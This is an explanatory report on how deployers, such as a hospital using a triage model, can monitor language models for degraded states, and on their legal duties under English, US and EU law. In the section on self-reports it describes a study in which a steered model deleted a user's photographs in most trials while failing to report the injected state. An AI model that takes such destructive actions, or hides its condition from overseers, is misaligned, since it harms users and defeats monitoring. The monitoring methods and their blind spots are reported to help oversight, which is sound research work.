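A hospital that cannot read a model's hidden states can read those of a different model instead. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an open-weight "observer" model the source passages, a question, and an answer that another model had written. The observer wrote nothing, but a probe read its hidden states and estimated the probability that the answer contained something the passages did not support. The observer needs only text, so this works even if the hospital uses the first model through a rented service.

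The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers that people had checked. It scored between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observers, and the smallest observer did almost as well as the largest. Each check took between 60 and 198 milliseconds, fast enough for a triage desk. To test the probe on an unfamiliar model, they retrained it without that model's answers and estimated that its score dropped by no more than about 0.02.

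This method would work for the invented blood thinner, because the patient's own answers can serve as the source passages, though not for a rating that is medically wrong but consistent with everything the patient typed. The researchers make no claim about medicine, law or finance, and all six models that wrote the test answers date from 2023.

The probe also did worse on the models that made fewer errors. Its F1 score, which falls with missed errors and false alarms, was 0.40 on two commercial models that wrote unsupported content in about one answer in ten. With the same alarm threshold, it was as high as 0.76 across all six models. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using its own cases.

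Observers can also have technical faults. When the researchers accidentally ran theirs at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A hospital that relies on an observer therefore needs to test it, as well as the system it monitors, after every change.

### Asking the model

The evidence suggests that asking a model whether something is wrong works poorly, though it would be much simpler. When Miftakhova and Zaytsev asked their models how confident they were before answering, the replies scored between 0.48 and 0.61, close to guessing. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their observers outright whether an answer contained unsupported content, the replies scored between 0.42 and 0.73, far below probes reading the same observers. Rathmayr's team tried only one wording, so a better question might narrow the gap.

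*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can report a state that someone has deliberately put them in. As in Anthropic's steering experiments, Ferrara added a pattern to the hidden states of three open-weight models. The pattern separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. The models did neutral tasks with the pattern active, then answered questions about whether anything had changed, choosing from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

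They almost never chose pain:

- The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so in none of 2,880 trials.
- For the two smaller models, the rate was zero in 35 of 36 combinations of model version, wording and strength. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when it could see only its own earlier text without the pattern.
- When Ferrara kept the pattern active during the question, at about the strength used in earlier research, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of trials.

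A probe could still tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy at the point where the model was about to report. The pattern also affected behaviour. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern. A deployer who relied on the model's own reports would have had no warning of this.

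Training can improve these reports, but only for states the trainers anticipated. After brief extra training, models named the injected state correctly in every test on new tasks. But when Ferrara trained a Qwen model on some states and tested it on others, using the same form of question, the model named the new states correctly at most 6 per cent of the time. It called sadness "pain" in every trial.

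An outside reader may detect such a state better than the affected model does. With the pattern at its highest strength, a copy of the model without it read the answers as if another person had written them, and identified pain in 15 to 79 per cent of trials. This supports giving a suspicious conversation to a second model instead of questioning the first. But Ferrara produced these states artificially, and a state caused by a faulty update might leave different traces.

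### Internal "stress" with correct answers

A monitor that reads hidden states can also raise an alarm about a model that is working well. In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) showed five open-weight models pictures, each with two captions, one accurate and one with its meaning changed, and asked which caption fitted better. They looked only at the 79 to 85 per cent of cases where the model chose correctly with the captions in either order. Even then, a caption with a changed meaning shifted the hidden states more than a harmless rewording did.

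The researchers call this "stress sensitivity" and say that it is not evidence of failure or hallucination. To reject a false caption, a model has to detect that it conflicts with the picture, so some internal shift may be part of getting the answer right. The final choice also depends only on which caption scores higher, and hidden states can change a lot without changing that order. Among three sizes of one model, the shift was nearly seven times as large in the biggest as in the smallest, but the share of correct choices was almost the same.

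Similarly, Anthropic's "afraid" vector rose when a user described a dangerous overdose. If a hospital restricted its triage model whenever such a measure rose, it might stop using the model for the most seriously ill patients even when the model was handling their cases correctly. Before using an internal signal as an alarm, the hospital has to show that the model's ratings are wrong more often when the signal is high.

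### Asking the same question several times

A hospital that sees only the model's text can still check whether the model gives the same answer each time. With semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, the hospital asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out they are. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. Ten answers that all mean "urgent" give an entropy of 0. If five mean "urgent" and five mean "can wait", the entropy is about 0.69, the highest possible with two groups. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that the method takes five to ten times as much computation as producing one answer and adds a delay of several seconds.

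This approach can miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, studied models that call other software, such as a loan calculator, and sometimes choose the wrong program or enter the wrong numbers. One of their methods repeated each request and flagged the call if the results disagreed. Almost every flagged call was wrong, but the method caught only 79 per cent of the wrong calls by one model and 45 per cent of those by another, presumably because the models often repeated the same mistake.

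Healy and colleagues' own probe needed only one run, but it was 73 to 86 per cent accurate, compared with about 94 per cent for repetition. Accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. For the model with the 45 per cent catch rate, the repetition figures imply that only about 11 per cent of the calls were wrong. On that mix of calls, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been about 89 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the probe.

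### Checking the whole system

The methods so far apply to single answers, whereas a degraded state is a rise in the error rate. A deployer can look for that rise directly by giving the system the same test every day. Suppose the hospital runs 100 past cases with known outcomes each morning and investigates if the model gets six or more wrong. At the baseline of 2 errors in 100, chance alone would trigger an investigation about one day in 65. If the rate had risen to 8 in 100, the test would trigger one on about 82 per cent of days. These figures treat the errors as independent, which is only roughly true when the cases never change, but using the same cases lets the hospital see which ratings changed overnight.

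A daily test is best at catching a bad update that affects everyone. It would probably have missed Anthropic's server fault in its early weeks, when 0.8 per cent of requests to one model went to the wrong servers, because on average fewer than one of the 100 test cases would have been misrouted. It would also miss errors that arise in live conversations, unless some test cases arrived in pieces, as real ones do.

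Hospitals can also pool the problems that staff report. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring a model by capability, such as summarizing or translating, instead of checking each task separately. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but the pattern becomes clear only when someone combines the reports and finds that the errors occur when the input is too long.

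Combining reports from several tasks makes it easier to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose three tasks each normally produce four reports a month, and this month each produces eight. Chance would produce eight or more reports for a given task about one month in 20, so a manager looking at one task might reasonably ignore the increase. But chance would produce a combined total of 24 or more only about one month in 700.

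Kellogg and colleagues have not tested their proposal in a hospital. They acknowledge that few automatic measures have been validated, and that a second model acting as judge would also need checking. Because updates can happen without notice, the hospital should run the daily test even when nothing seems to have changed.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems in use, but few settled practices or validated methods for doing it. The survey drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The unsolved problems it lists include detecting drift (a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour) and keeping records across many servers. How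 often to monitor is still an open question. *AI Monitoring*, by IHI, a US organisation that works to improve health care, says that most health systems rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because no ready-made tools track performance continuously.

### How many alarms are right?

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 triage cases a month, 2 per cent of them while its AI system is in a degraded state. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of those cases and 5 per cent of the rest would raise 650 alarms a month, of which 490 would be false.

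| | Degraded | Not degraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about one in four alarms is correct (160 of 650). In general, if *p* is the share of cases in a degraded state, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is small, reducing *f* helps more than raising *s*. Catching every degraded case would still leave less than a third of alarms correct, whereas reducing *f* to 1 per cent would make about 62 per cent of them correct.

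An alarm still raises the chance that a case is degraded from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.4 per cent. But a degraded state only makes errors more likely. If the model rates 8 in 100 patients wrongly in that state, about 13 of the 160 true alarms would involve a wrong rating. Whether that justifies 650 interruptions a month depends on what staff do in response and what their response costs.

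Real monitors have the same problem. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to find the token at which a false passage begins. One scored an AUROC of 0.90, yet only 32 per cent of its flags were correct, because such tokens made up 2.4 per cent of the text. IHI describes a model, apparently not a language model, that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. Its AUROC met the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. IHI warns that staff who receive alerts like these soon learn to ignore them.

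The calculation treats every case separately, which is too pessimistic for some faults. If the 200 degraded cases follow one another after a bad update, the hospital can look at groups of cases. In 20 consecutive cases, the monitor would flag about 16 if the system were degraded and about one if it were not. A rule that required five flags in a block of 20 would almost never miss such a fault, and in normal operation it would give a false alarm only about once a month. This assumes that false flags occur at random. If frightened patients tend to set off the monitor, a night with many of them could look like a faulty update.

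Errors that arise when a patient reveals facts one at a time are harder to catch this way. They can occur in any conversation, even when the ones before and after it are normal, so the hospital has no run of bad cases to detect. To catch these errors, it would still have to act on single alarms, about three-quarters of which would be false.

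## When does a deployer owe a duty of care under the common law?

A deployer owes a duty of care mainly to people it is already responsible for, such as a hospital's patients, a law firm's clients or an employer's workers. Using a language model does not remove that duty, whether or not the model is in a degraded state. Strangers and people who lose only money have weaker claims. Judges develop these common law rules case by case, and few cases about AI have reached the courts so far.

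### The UK Legal Statement

The main English guidance is a Legal Statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, published on 7 July 2026 according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Six barristers drafted it for the taskforce, which is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law would treat unintended harm.

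The Legal Statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will consider it and find it persuasive. Whittaker, who advised the drafters, points out that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The drafters see no reason in principle why negligence law could not cover AI failures, but the Law Gazette quotes them as admitting that it "does not appear to have been so applied to date".

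The Legal Statement leaves out issues that arise from public authorities' use of AI, but it still seems to cover state hospitals. The taskforce's leading example is an NHS Trust, the kind of public body that runs hospitals in England. A patient's injury claim is an ordinary negligence claim, whoever runs the hospital.

### Relationships that already carry a duty

A radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty of care with or without software. The taskforce used this example, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* recounts, to show that AI often makes no difference to whether a duty exists. Similarly, a solicitor who drafts advice with a language model already owes a duty to the client, and an employer who uses one to write instructions for handling chemicals already owes a duty to the workers.

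The common law therefore does not need a special duty to monitor AI. The hospital's duty is to take reasonable care of its patients, which may require watching for degraded states. A patient's lawyer would have to prove that the model was in a degraded state to show that the hospital breached its duty, but not to show that the duty existed.

Replacing a person with a model closes off one route to compensation. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. A model is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. If a model had replaced the receptionist in *Darnley*, the injured man's lawyers would have had to look for carelessness by someone else. A nurse might have ignored the model's obvious mistake, which would make the hospital vicariously liable, or managers might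 have chosen the model badly or failed to test it.

### When the hospital answers for someone else's tool

A patient can sometimes hold a hospital liable without showing that its own staff were careless, because the hospital owes a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to make sure that care is taken. An organisation with this duty can hire someone else to do the task, but remains liable if that person does it negligently.

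The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that an outside contractor had provided. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, and it listed the features that such cases usually share:

- The injured person is a patient, a child or someone else who depends on the defendant for protection.
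- The two already had a relationship that put the injured person in the defendant's care.
- The injured person had no control over how the defendant chose to meet its obligations.
- The defendant handed over a task that was an integral part of that care.
- The contractor was negligent in carrying out that very task.

The taskforce applied this to an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. It reasoned that diagnosis is an integral part of the health care the Trust has taken responsibility for providing, so the Trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer for a defect (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). According to A&O Shearman, the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The Trust could then ask a court to make the developer pay a share under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

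A hospital's liability for the developer's carelessness is the strongest protection English negligence law offers a patient harmed by a degraded model, because the claim doesn't depend on how well the hospital monitored the model. If the developer carelessly installs a bad update overnight and the model classifies a heart attack as indigestion, the hospital may have to pay damages even if reasonable monitoring would not have caught the change before morning.

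The protection may be less complete than it sounds, because *Woodland* requires the contractor to have been negligent. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the rule in those terms. A tool can be defective even if its maker was careful. Anthropic's compiler bug, which came and went with unrelated conditions, is the kind of fault that a careful company might miss. If neither the developer nor the hospital was careless, a court that followed *Woodland* strictly could find nobody liable in negligence.

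The other doubt is whether buying a tool counts as handing over a task. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made metal tool hit a worker in the eye. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and had no way of knowing about the fault. Parliament reversed the result in 1969, but only for employees. A hospital could argue that a triage model is more like the metal tool than the swimming contractor. The argument is weak if only the model assesses patients, since the hospital has then handed over the assessment. The argument is stronger if a nurse examines every patient and treats the model's rating as a suggestion.

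### Taking on responsibility, and the effect of updates

People can also acquire a duty by taking on responsibility for someone who relies on them. English courts apply this idea most often to advice that causes financial loss. For example, a bank that gives a reference for a customer can owe a duty to the business that asked for it, even without a contract between them.

The taskforce extended the idea to software updates, suggesting that an application developer, or anyone else in the supply chain, is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks of harm. The reasoning is that a company that repeatedly fixes dangers has shown that it controls them and has led people to expect it to continue.

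The supporting authority is thin. A&O Shearman traces the point to *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the owner of allegedly stolen bitcoin sued the developers of Bitcoin's software. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers owed duties to owners because they actively updated the code. But this ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and it concerned fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty, rather than a duty of care.

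The suggestion also seems to reward companies that leave faults alone. A&O Shearman accepts that this incentive exists but thinks other pressures outweigh it. A developer that stops issuing fixes makes an accident more likely, and if a court finds that a duty existed anyway, failing to issue the fix may be the breach. The incentive hardly arises for the hospital, because it owes its patients a duty whether or not it monitors the model.

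### Further up the supply chain

A duty is harder to establish against companies further from the patient. The taskforce thought that the developer of a narrow application, such as software for reading scans, may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the application's output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would struggle to spot them, and that the errors would cause harm.

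A hidden degraded state fits that description closely. If a developer learns that an update has made its triage system underrate chest pain, while the system's explanations look as convincing as before, it knows of a likely error that nurses will find hard to detect. The model's condition may therefore help determine whether the developer owes a duty, though it does not affect whether the hospital owes one.

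The case for a duty of care is weaker against the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. The taskforce considered such a developer unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. One model may write advertisements, mark homework and sort patients, and its developer may not know about most of these uses. English judges are also reluctant to recognise a duty to a group of people with no clear limits. But the taskforce did not rule out a duty where both the use and the harm are foreseeable, and a developer that advertises its model to hospitals would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the model's use in triage.

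These rules all concern harm from a product used more or less as intended. English law usually imposes no duty to stop a third person from causing harm, but makes an exception for someone who created a "source of danger" that the third person then set off. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a widow sued a British shipping company after her husband died dismantling an old tanker in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the company owed him a duty, because it had helped sell the ship knowing it would probably end up in a yard with dangerous working practices.

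By the same reasoning, a company that released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could use it for certain kinds of harm, might owe a duty to the victims. The taskforce called this "not impossible" but expected such cases to be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose systems. It compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people but does not normally have to compensate the victims. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing a powerful model could do far more damage than misusing a knife.

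Source-of-danger liability therefore adds little to the law on degraded states, where the harm usually comes from the system itself and not from a criminal who misuses it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* offers claimants a more promising passage. It quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Taken alone, this would cover almost any bad output, but Freshfields places it in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the system's autonomy breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm. A claimant would presumably still have to establish a duty first.

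### How US law differs

US courts start from a broader rule for physical injury. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, even to strangers. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to summarise the law. They are not themselves law, but many courts follow them. Courts can make exceptions to the duty for whole classes of case on policy grounds, and the details vary between states.

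The rule covers affirmative conduct, which means doing something risky rather than failing to help. A company has no general duty to warn a stranger about a heart attack it did nothing to cause. The line is hard to draw for a chatbot. If the system tells a man with chest pain that he can safely wait until morning, the company did not cause his heart attack, but its product may have caused him to stay at home. In the similar English case *Darnley*, the court treated the receptionist's misleading statement as the hospital's own act, not as a failure to help.

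An undertaking can also create a duty. Someone who provides a service, even for free, must take reasonable care if they know or should know that it will reduce another person's risk of physical harm, and if either carelessness would increase that risk or people rely on the service. A hospital that offers an online symptom checker has probably given such an undertaking, and a company that advertises a feature for spotting users in crisis may have too. This rule is the American counterpart of the taskforce's point about updates.

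A duty of care is much harder to establish when the claimant has lost only money. Neither English nor American law recognises a general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, and a claimant normally needs some closer connection with the defendant. In the New York case *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of a shipment and send the certificate to the buyer. The certified weight was too high, so the buyer overpaid. The court held that the weighers owed the buyer a duty because they knew exactly who would rely on the certificate and why. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants certified a company's balance sheet, and a lender they had not known about relied on it and lost money. The same court rejected a duty in negligence, fearing that a single careless mistake could otherwise make accountants liable to an unlimited number of people.

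This leaves a gap in high-stakes uses where the loss is a job, a home or a loan. A law firm that relies on a degraded model owes its client a duty, because the client hired the firm for its advice. A landlord that uses a model to screen tenants has no such relationship with the people it rejects. If a faulty update makes the model reject twice as many suitable applicants, those applicants may have claims under discrimination or consumer law but will struggle to show a duty of care.

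Both legal systems also restrict claims for mental harm without physical injury. Under the *Restatement*, a claimant can usually recover for serious emotional harm only if the defendant's carelessness put them in immediate physical danger, if they saw a close relative suffer a sudden injury, or if they had a relationship with the defendant in which carelessness was especially likely to cause such harm. A therapy provider might have that kind of relationship with a claimant, but it is uncertain whether a company with a general chatbot would.

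American defendants can also argue, as some companies have, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their models write. English defendants lack this argument. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, reports that US courts have decided the point both ways and that the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

### Two companies that answered for what their systems wrote

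Courts and tribunals have already held companies responsible for false statements by automated systems. The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was a small claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website where the airline explained this.

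Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* takes the same general position for Canada, that chatbots are not separate legal entities and so companies can be responsible for their mistakes.

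The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt* does not bind other courts, but an English court would probably reach the same result. The taskforce thought a court would normally treat statements by a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own. *Moffatt* is also a rare successful negligence claim for pure economic loss from a chatbot, and it succeeded because the airline was dealing with its own customer.

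The other case comes from Germany, which does not use the common law. Google's search engine places an "AI Overview", a summary written by a model, above some of its results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It connected the publisher and a related company to businesses they had nothing to do with. None of the pages it cited made that connection.

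The publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026 and then went to court. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and therefore had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation of the law. It added that users could check the links and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

The court rejected these arguments on 28 May. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the model had organised and evaluated the material in its own words and added claims found in none of the sources. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the pages cited. A false statement was not excused because readers might check it. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each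 violation, but rejected the publishers' request on two points. ASIS International reported that Google had announced it would appeal.

The Munich ruling is weaker evidence of a duty of care than *Moffatt*. The publishers wanted an injunction, an order to stop, and under German law they did not have to show that Google was at fault. The court also treated Google as the system's developer, whereas a hospital that rents a model could not influence its algorithms in the same way. An English court might also disagree about whose statement it was, since the taskforce thought a model's developer would not usually count as making its chatbot's statements.

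Neither decision depended on the system being in a degraded state, and one wrong answer was enough in each case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and nobody in Munich tried to show that the model was making more errors than usual. The Munich court granted the order even though the statements had stopped appearing, because Google had not promised to keep them from returning and the court could not rule out that the algorithms would produce them again. A court could respond the same way to a deployer that says a bad update is no longer running.

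### The hospital and the stranger

The hospital with the triage model clearly owes a duty to the patients at its desk. *Darnley* establishes this duty in England, and a US hospital would owe one too. Because the harm is physical, the limits on claims for economic loss don't apply. The hospital also owes its nurses a separate duty as their employer, which applies, for example, if a model that plans the night shift sends a nurse alone to a violent patient.

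The duty does not extend to everyone who suffers when a patient dies. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), two girls saw their father die of a heart attack more than a year after a hospital had allegedly failed to diagnose his heart disease. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital owed the daughters no duty to protect them from psychiatric illness caused by seeing his death. If the triage model's output leads to a man being sent home and his daughter later sees him die, she probably could not claim for her own psychiatric illness, although his estate could sue over his death.

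The law is less certain for a company with a general chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is free to the public, and late at night a man the company knows nothing about types that his chest hurts and asks whether he can wait until morning. The chatbot tells him he can. The company never agreed to treat him, and it has millions of other users who ask about everything from recipes to tax. Those facts count against a duty in England. In his favour, the injury is physical, the company surely knows that people ask chatbots about their health, and the answer kept him at home.

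The company would probably point to a notice saying that the chatbot makes mistakes and is no substitute for a doctor. The notice could help it argue that the user should not have relied on the answer. It would not settle the case, because English legislation prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

How the company presents the chatbot may matter most. A shop whose customer-service assistant happens to answer a question about chest pain has given people little reason to rely on it for medical advice. A company that advertises a health assistant invites such questions, and is much closer to the narrow application developer in the taskforce's example. Similarly, Vos thinks a company may well be liable if it markets chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how they respond to questions about self-harm.

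Evidence of a degraded state would strengthen the stranger's case, because it makes the harm easier to foresee. *Raine v OpenAI*, the California lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, may test this. The teenager's family argues that OpenAI owed vulnerable users a duty to build in protective measures. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to seek help from crisis services, which bears more on whether the company took enough care than on whether it owed a duty of care. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Mandagere. A claimant could use OpenAI's admission about long conversations to show that the company foresaw the danger. Under the taskforce's reasoning, the claimant could also cite OpenAI's later safety changes as evidence that it had assumed responsibility for that danger.

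## What do statutes and regulators require deployers to monitor and stop?

European Union law will require many deployers to monitor their AI systems and stop using any that become dangerous, but not before December 2027. The United States has no general rule of this kind. Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care for deployers in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Federal guidance on monitoring banks' models does not cover language models.

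### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 26 of the EU AI Act lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 26*, mentions instructions, risks and incidents but not a model's internal state, so whether a degraded state matters has to be worked out for each duty.

Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers must take steps to ensure that they follow the developer's instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the accuracy the developer found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, which in effect means listing the degraded states the developer knows about. If the instructions for the triage model call for a new session with each patient, a hospital that keeps one session open all night breaches Article 26 even if every rating is correct. If the developer has never tested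 long sessions, the instructions may not mention them, in which case the hospital can run one without breaching this duty.

Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty applies at all times, because the overseer has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Authority may be the hardest of these to arrange. For example, a night nurse lacks it if they can see that the AI system's ratings have gone wrong but must wait for a manager to arrive at nine before acting.

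Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control the data. If the link to patients' records fails and the hospital keeps using the model, the hospital is arguably in breach, because the model is then rating patients without information it was designed to use.

Deployers must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the developer's instructions tell hospitals to run a fixed set of test cases every morning, the hospitals must run them. If the instructions only recommend "regular review", a hospital could argue that a monthly report is enough, although a monthly average can hide a degraded state. The article doesn't require anyone to read hidden states, and a developer that rents out its model could hardly tell customers to do so.

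### When the deployer must suspend use

A deployer must suspend a system if the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in a risk. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the developer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules.

Article 79 takes its definition of risk from EU product-safety law. The definition covers potential harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose and normal use. A regulator that accepts the triage system presumably accepts its baseline of 2 bad ratings in 100 urgent patients, but a rise to 8 in 100 would be hard to defend as acceptable. A degraded state in a high-stakes use would therefore usually trigger the duty to suspend, and the word "may" means the hospital can't wait for proof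 or an injury.

It is less clear how much evidence gives a deployer "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The monitor in the earlier example raised 650 alarms a month, most of them false. If every alarm required suspension, the hospital would have to switch the system off about twenty times a day. Under a more workable reading, the hospital would check the patient after a single alarm and suspend the system after a cluster of alarms or a failed daily test. No court has interpreted the phrase, since the duty does not yet apply. The phrase also makes the monitoring duty important, because a deployer that did not monitor its system might never have a reason to suspend it.

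The duty to suspend in Article 26 applies to the whole system. The article does not provide for a lesser restriction, such as hiding the ratings for children, or an exception for when the fallback is worse. On a night when tired nurses would make more mistakes than the degraded model, suspending it would harm more patients. The hospital could argue that a risk is acceptable when the only alternative is a greater one, but Article 26 does not include that comparison. It also has no test for when use can resume.

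A separate rule requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty depends on the outcome, whatever state the system was in. A death caused by a bad rating may be reportable even if the model was performing at its baseline. If the system was degraded one night but the nurses caught every bad rating, that is not a serious incident, though the hospital probably had reason to suspend the system.

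Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs can show when a degraded state began and which patients it affected. If the deployer rents the model, the developer may hold the most useful logs, such as the record of which server handled a request. An injured patient in England usually has three years to start a claim, so the hospital may have lawfully deleted the evidence before the patient sues.

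A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A patient who wants compensation must instead rely on national negligence law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Which systems are high-risk

In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that does not match the ordinary idea of high stakes. A system can qualify in two ways. It is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and emergency triage. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment.

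Some dangerous uses are in neither group. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not the same kind of tool in a private law firm. If a faulty update made the firm's model invent court decisions, a client could lose a case or a home, and Article 26 would not apply.

Article 26 may not cover a general chatbot, for a different reason. Annex III covers systems *intended* for the listed uses, and the developer defines the intended purpose in its instructions and marketing. If a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot that its developer never offered for triage, Article 26 may not apply, even though nobody has tested the chatbot for triage and the hospital has no baseline for it.

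A hospital that officially adopts the chatbot could take on heavier duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's obligations. Rules that the EU amended in 2026 then require the original developer to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give technical access for testing. But the original developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single nurse's unofficial use of the chatbot probably wouldn't make the hospital a developer, so such use could remain outside both sets of duties.

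### The postponed dates

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff training in AI |
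| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 26, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 26, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A triage model could fall into both high-risk groups, because software that helps assess patients is often a medical device. The amended dates include no exception for a system in both groups, so a careful hospital would prepare for December 2027.

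The high-risk rules also exempt systems that a developer put on the market before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a copy of such a triage system in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26 until the developer significantly changed its design. The exemption may not last long for systems built on language models, since replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, though a small update that accidentally made the model worse might not.

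Until its postponed rules take effect in December 2027, the AI Act requires deployers to do little about degraded states. They must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. A hospital could include the signs of a degraded state in its AI training for nurses. The law firm COBALT notes that the postponement did not affect the transparency rules, including the duty to tell people when a system is being used to read their emotions. None of these rules requires a deployer to measure error rates.

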